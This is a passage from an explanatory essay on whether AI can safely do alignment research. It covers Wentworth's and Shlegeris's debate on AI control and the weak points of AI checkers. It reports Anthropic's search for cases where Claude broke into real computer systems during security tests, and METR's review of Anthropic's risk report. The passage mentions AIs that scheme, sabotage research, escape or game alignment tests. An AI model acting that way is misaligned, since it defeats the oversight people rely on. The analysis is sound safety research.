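(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4.1%

That is a hundred times higher, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 4.1%. So the volume of AI research, its main advantage, helps little here, and one paper that tested the theory itself would help more.

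Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share training data and tendencies, and they can write far more papers than anybody can compare. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods for breaking a hard question into easier ones, such as debate, can't satisfactorily recombine the answers when their errors are related.

### Wentworth's case against focusing on scheming

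In the January 2025 post *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth criticises research on AI control, which means safeguards intended to work even if an AI tries to get around them. Wentworth argues that plausible but wrong work, or "slop", is a greater danger than scheming.

In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its first really useful AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine, but the company can't test it without building the superintelligence, so it builds one and finds out too late that the answer was wrong. The company could make this mistake even if it had already established that its AI wasn't scheming. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal might not help, because an argument that satisfies the company's researchers is much easier to find than a real solution.

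Several generations of AI may also come between the first useful one and superintelligence, and each has to help the next do real alignment work. If each of five generations has a 95% chance of passing on sound research, the chance that all five do is 77%.

One reader asked why an AI that produces slop about alignment wouldn't also produce slop about how to make itself smarter. The reply was that sloppy work can improve capabilities much more easily than it can solve alignment. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason for this difference. Capabilities researchers eventually learn from objective measures, such as revenue, whether their work succeeded, and they can try again if it failed. Alignment researchers must rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, and they may not survive a failure.

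Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research and is one of the main proponents of control, called the post a reasonable account of control's limitations. But Shlegeris found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort, since preventing early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems useful in almost any scenario. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had traced their disagreement to how likely early AIs are to scheme and how easily developers could fix it, but had not argued it out.

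Neither Wentworth nor Shlegeris has data that would settle which danger is larger. Wentworth's narrower point holds either way, because an honest AI can still be wrong. Shlegeris doesn't dispute this and also wants work on getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming.

### Proof, experiment and expert judgement

Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think that people can recognise a solution. Carlsmith considers this a reason for optimism about checking AI research, but a limited one. Scientists judge a colleague's paper partly by what they know of the colleague, who is usually trying to get the right answer. They have much less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely.

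How closely they can examine it depends on the field. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. Scientists can repeat an experiment, or test whether its explanation predicts something new, and Carlsmith thinks physics and biology have a good record of sorting sound work from unsound work in this way. In philosophy and much of politics, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing indefinitely. All five agendas involve some questions of this last kind:

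| Agenda | What a computer can check | What experiments can check | What experts have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe designs | Whether a proof is valid | Whether the world model predicts what happens | Whether the specification covers what people care about |
| Agent foundations | Whether a theorem follows from its definitions | A little, on small networks | Whether the definitions describe real goals |
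| Mechanistic interpretability | Very little | Whether changing part of a model has the predicted effect | Whether the method would find a goal that nobody planted |
| New training methods | Whether a safety theorem follows from its assumptions | How the trained models behave | Whether good behaviour comes from good goals |
| Human enhancement | Almost nothing | Whether enhanced people or emulations think better | Whether they would use their ability well |

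Provably safe design is the easiest agenda to check once someone has settled the specification and the world model. Agent foundations also produces theorems, but it is the hardest to check overall because most of the work is choosing the definitions. The other three agendas depend mainly on experiments, which can take twenty years for human enhancement.

Carlsmith would start by using AI labour to do an enormous amount of the research that experiments or proofs can check. Some of that labour would go into finding out how people can best judge the rest. For example, AIs could run many experiments on whether debate or other aids help people correctly answer questions they couldn't otherwise judge. As a temporary last resort, Carlsmith would accept research from AIs that might be scheming, provided that people could check it robustly and used it to rule out scheming later.

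Companies also want AI to do research in biology and physics, which is hard to check for similar reasons, so they have a commercial incentive to solve much of this problem. But they might automate those sciences only after AI research has sped up, when there is little time left for alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about the experiments. Nobody can safely release a superintelligence to see whether it turns against people, so alignment researchers have to measure substitutes, such as how weaker models behave in tests. They must again use judgement to decide how much those results reveal about the superintelligence. Even a routine test involves many smaller judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript.

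This objection means that a good record in physics isn't strong evidence that people will judge alignment experiments equally well, but it doesn't count against starting with experiments. Carlsmith accepts that any argument for trusting an AI researcher is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that people could make such an argument without major conceptual advances.

### How quickly mathematicians can check AI's work

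Mathematics is the easiest subject to check, and even there AI has begun to produce work faster than people can read it. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. Somebody could find that error in a day, but others may be harder to find. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves about 400 for people to read, which would take one expert more than eight working years at a week per manuscript.

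Experts can check a single important result much faster. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a famous prize problem. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also report that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. A proof checker can't detect missing credit. It also can't verify that a formal statement means what physicists want it to mean, so people still have to read the statement even if they never read the proof.

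The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now check authors as well as papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

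An alignment team could adopt the same rule and refuse to rely on any AI result until a member could explain it. That would catch some errors, but the team could use new results only as fast as its members learned them.

### Whether people have to understand the research

Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit how fast research can go before a handoff. Making the AIs smarter than a handoff requires usually wouldn't give the company in Plan C more usable research, because the company would have to hold the AIs back until people understood the work well enough to be sure it was correct. If a researcher needs ten days to produce a result and one day to understand somebody else's, even infinitely fast AIs could make the same staff only ten times as productive.

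People could save time by not studying everything. Carlsmith suggests that the AIs could keep working while humans read the results as they arrive and intervene only when they see a problem. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI periodically write a few new papers summarizing the findings of a large body of research. A second AI would read only those papers and try to predict the original research's conclusions, which would test how much of the research the papers had preserved. This would help people keep up, but an accurate summary would include any mistakes in the original research.

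The alternative is to let trusted AIs do the checking. Greenblatt and Larsen support this once the AIs are ready, and they think companies will tend to hand off too late because of a misplaced desire to stay involved. But someone first has to establish that the AI checkers can be trusted. Bowkis and colleagues recommend hiding errors in a collection of papers and counting how many the checkers find. This would give a miss rate for errors that someone thought to plant. As with planted goals in interpretability, the miss rate for other errors could be much higher.

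A recent AI check at Anthropic missed an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and the search found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agents had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

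The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The search was also easier because Claude had left traces in the transcripts, such as web addresses, whereas a conceptual mistake in an alignment paper leaves no such trace.

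### Why METR accepted that the risk was low

AI already helps judge whether AI is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, which covers Claude's own successors and related models. Claude might well find faults in the argument, but its approval can't be strong evidence that Claude itself is aligned. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating of this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

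METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

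A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are, but it is also of limited use for aligning a superintelligence. As models become capable enough to do that research, METR's main reason for considering them safe no longer applies, and developers will need good evidence of alignment instead, possibly soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

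Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Models do well on some alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught them to game the tests. Cotra thinks outside evaluators can't yet strictly verify companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra recommends that evaluators instead investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views, and rival companies could find out whether the same safety measures work on their own models.
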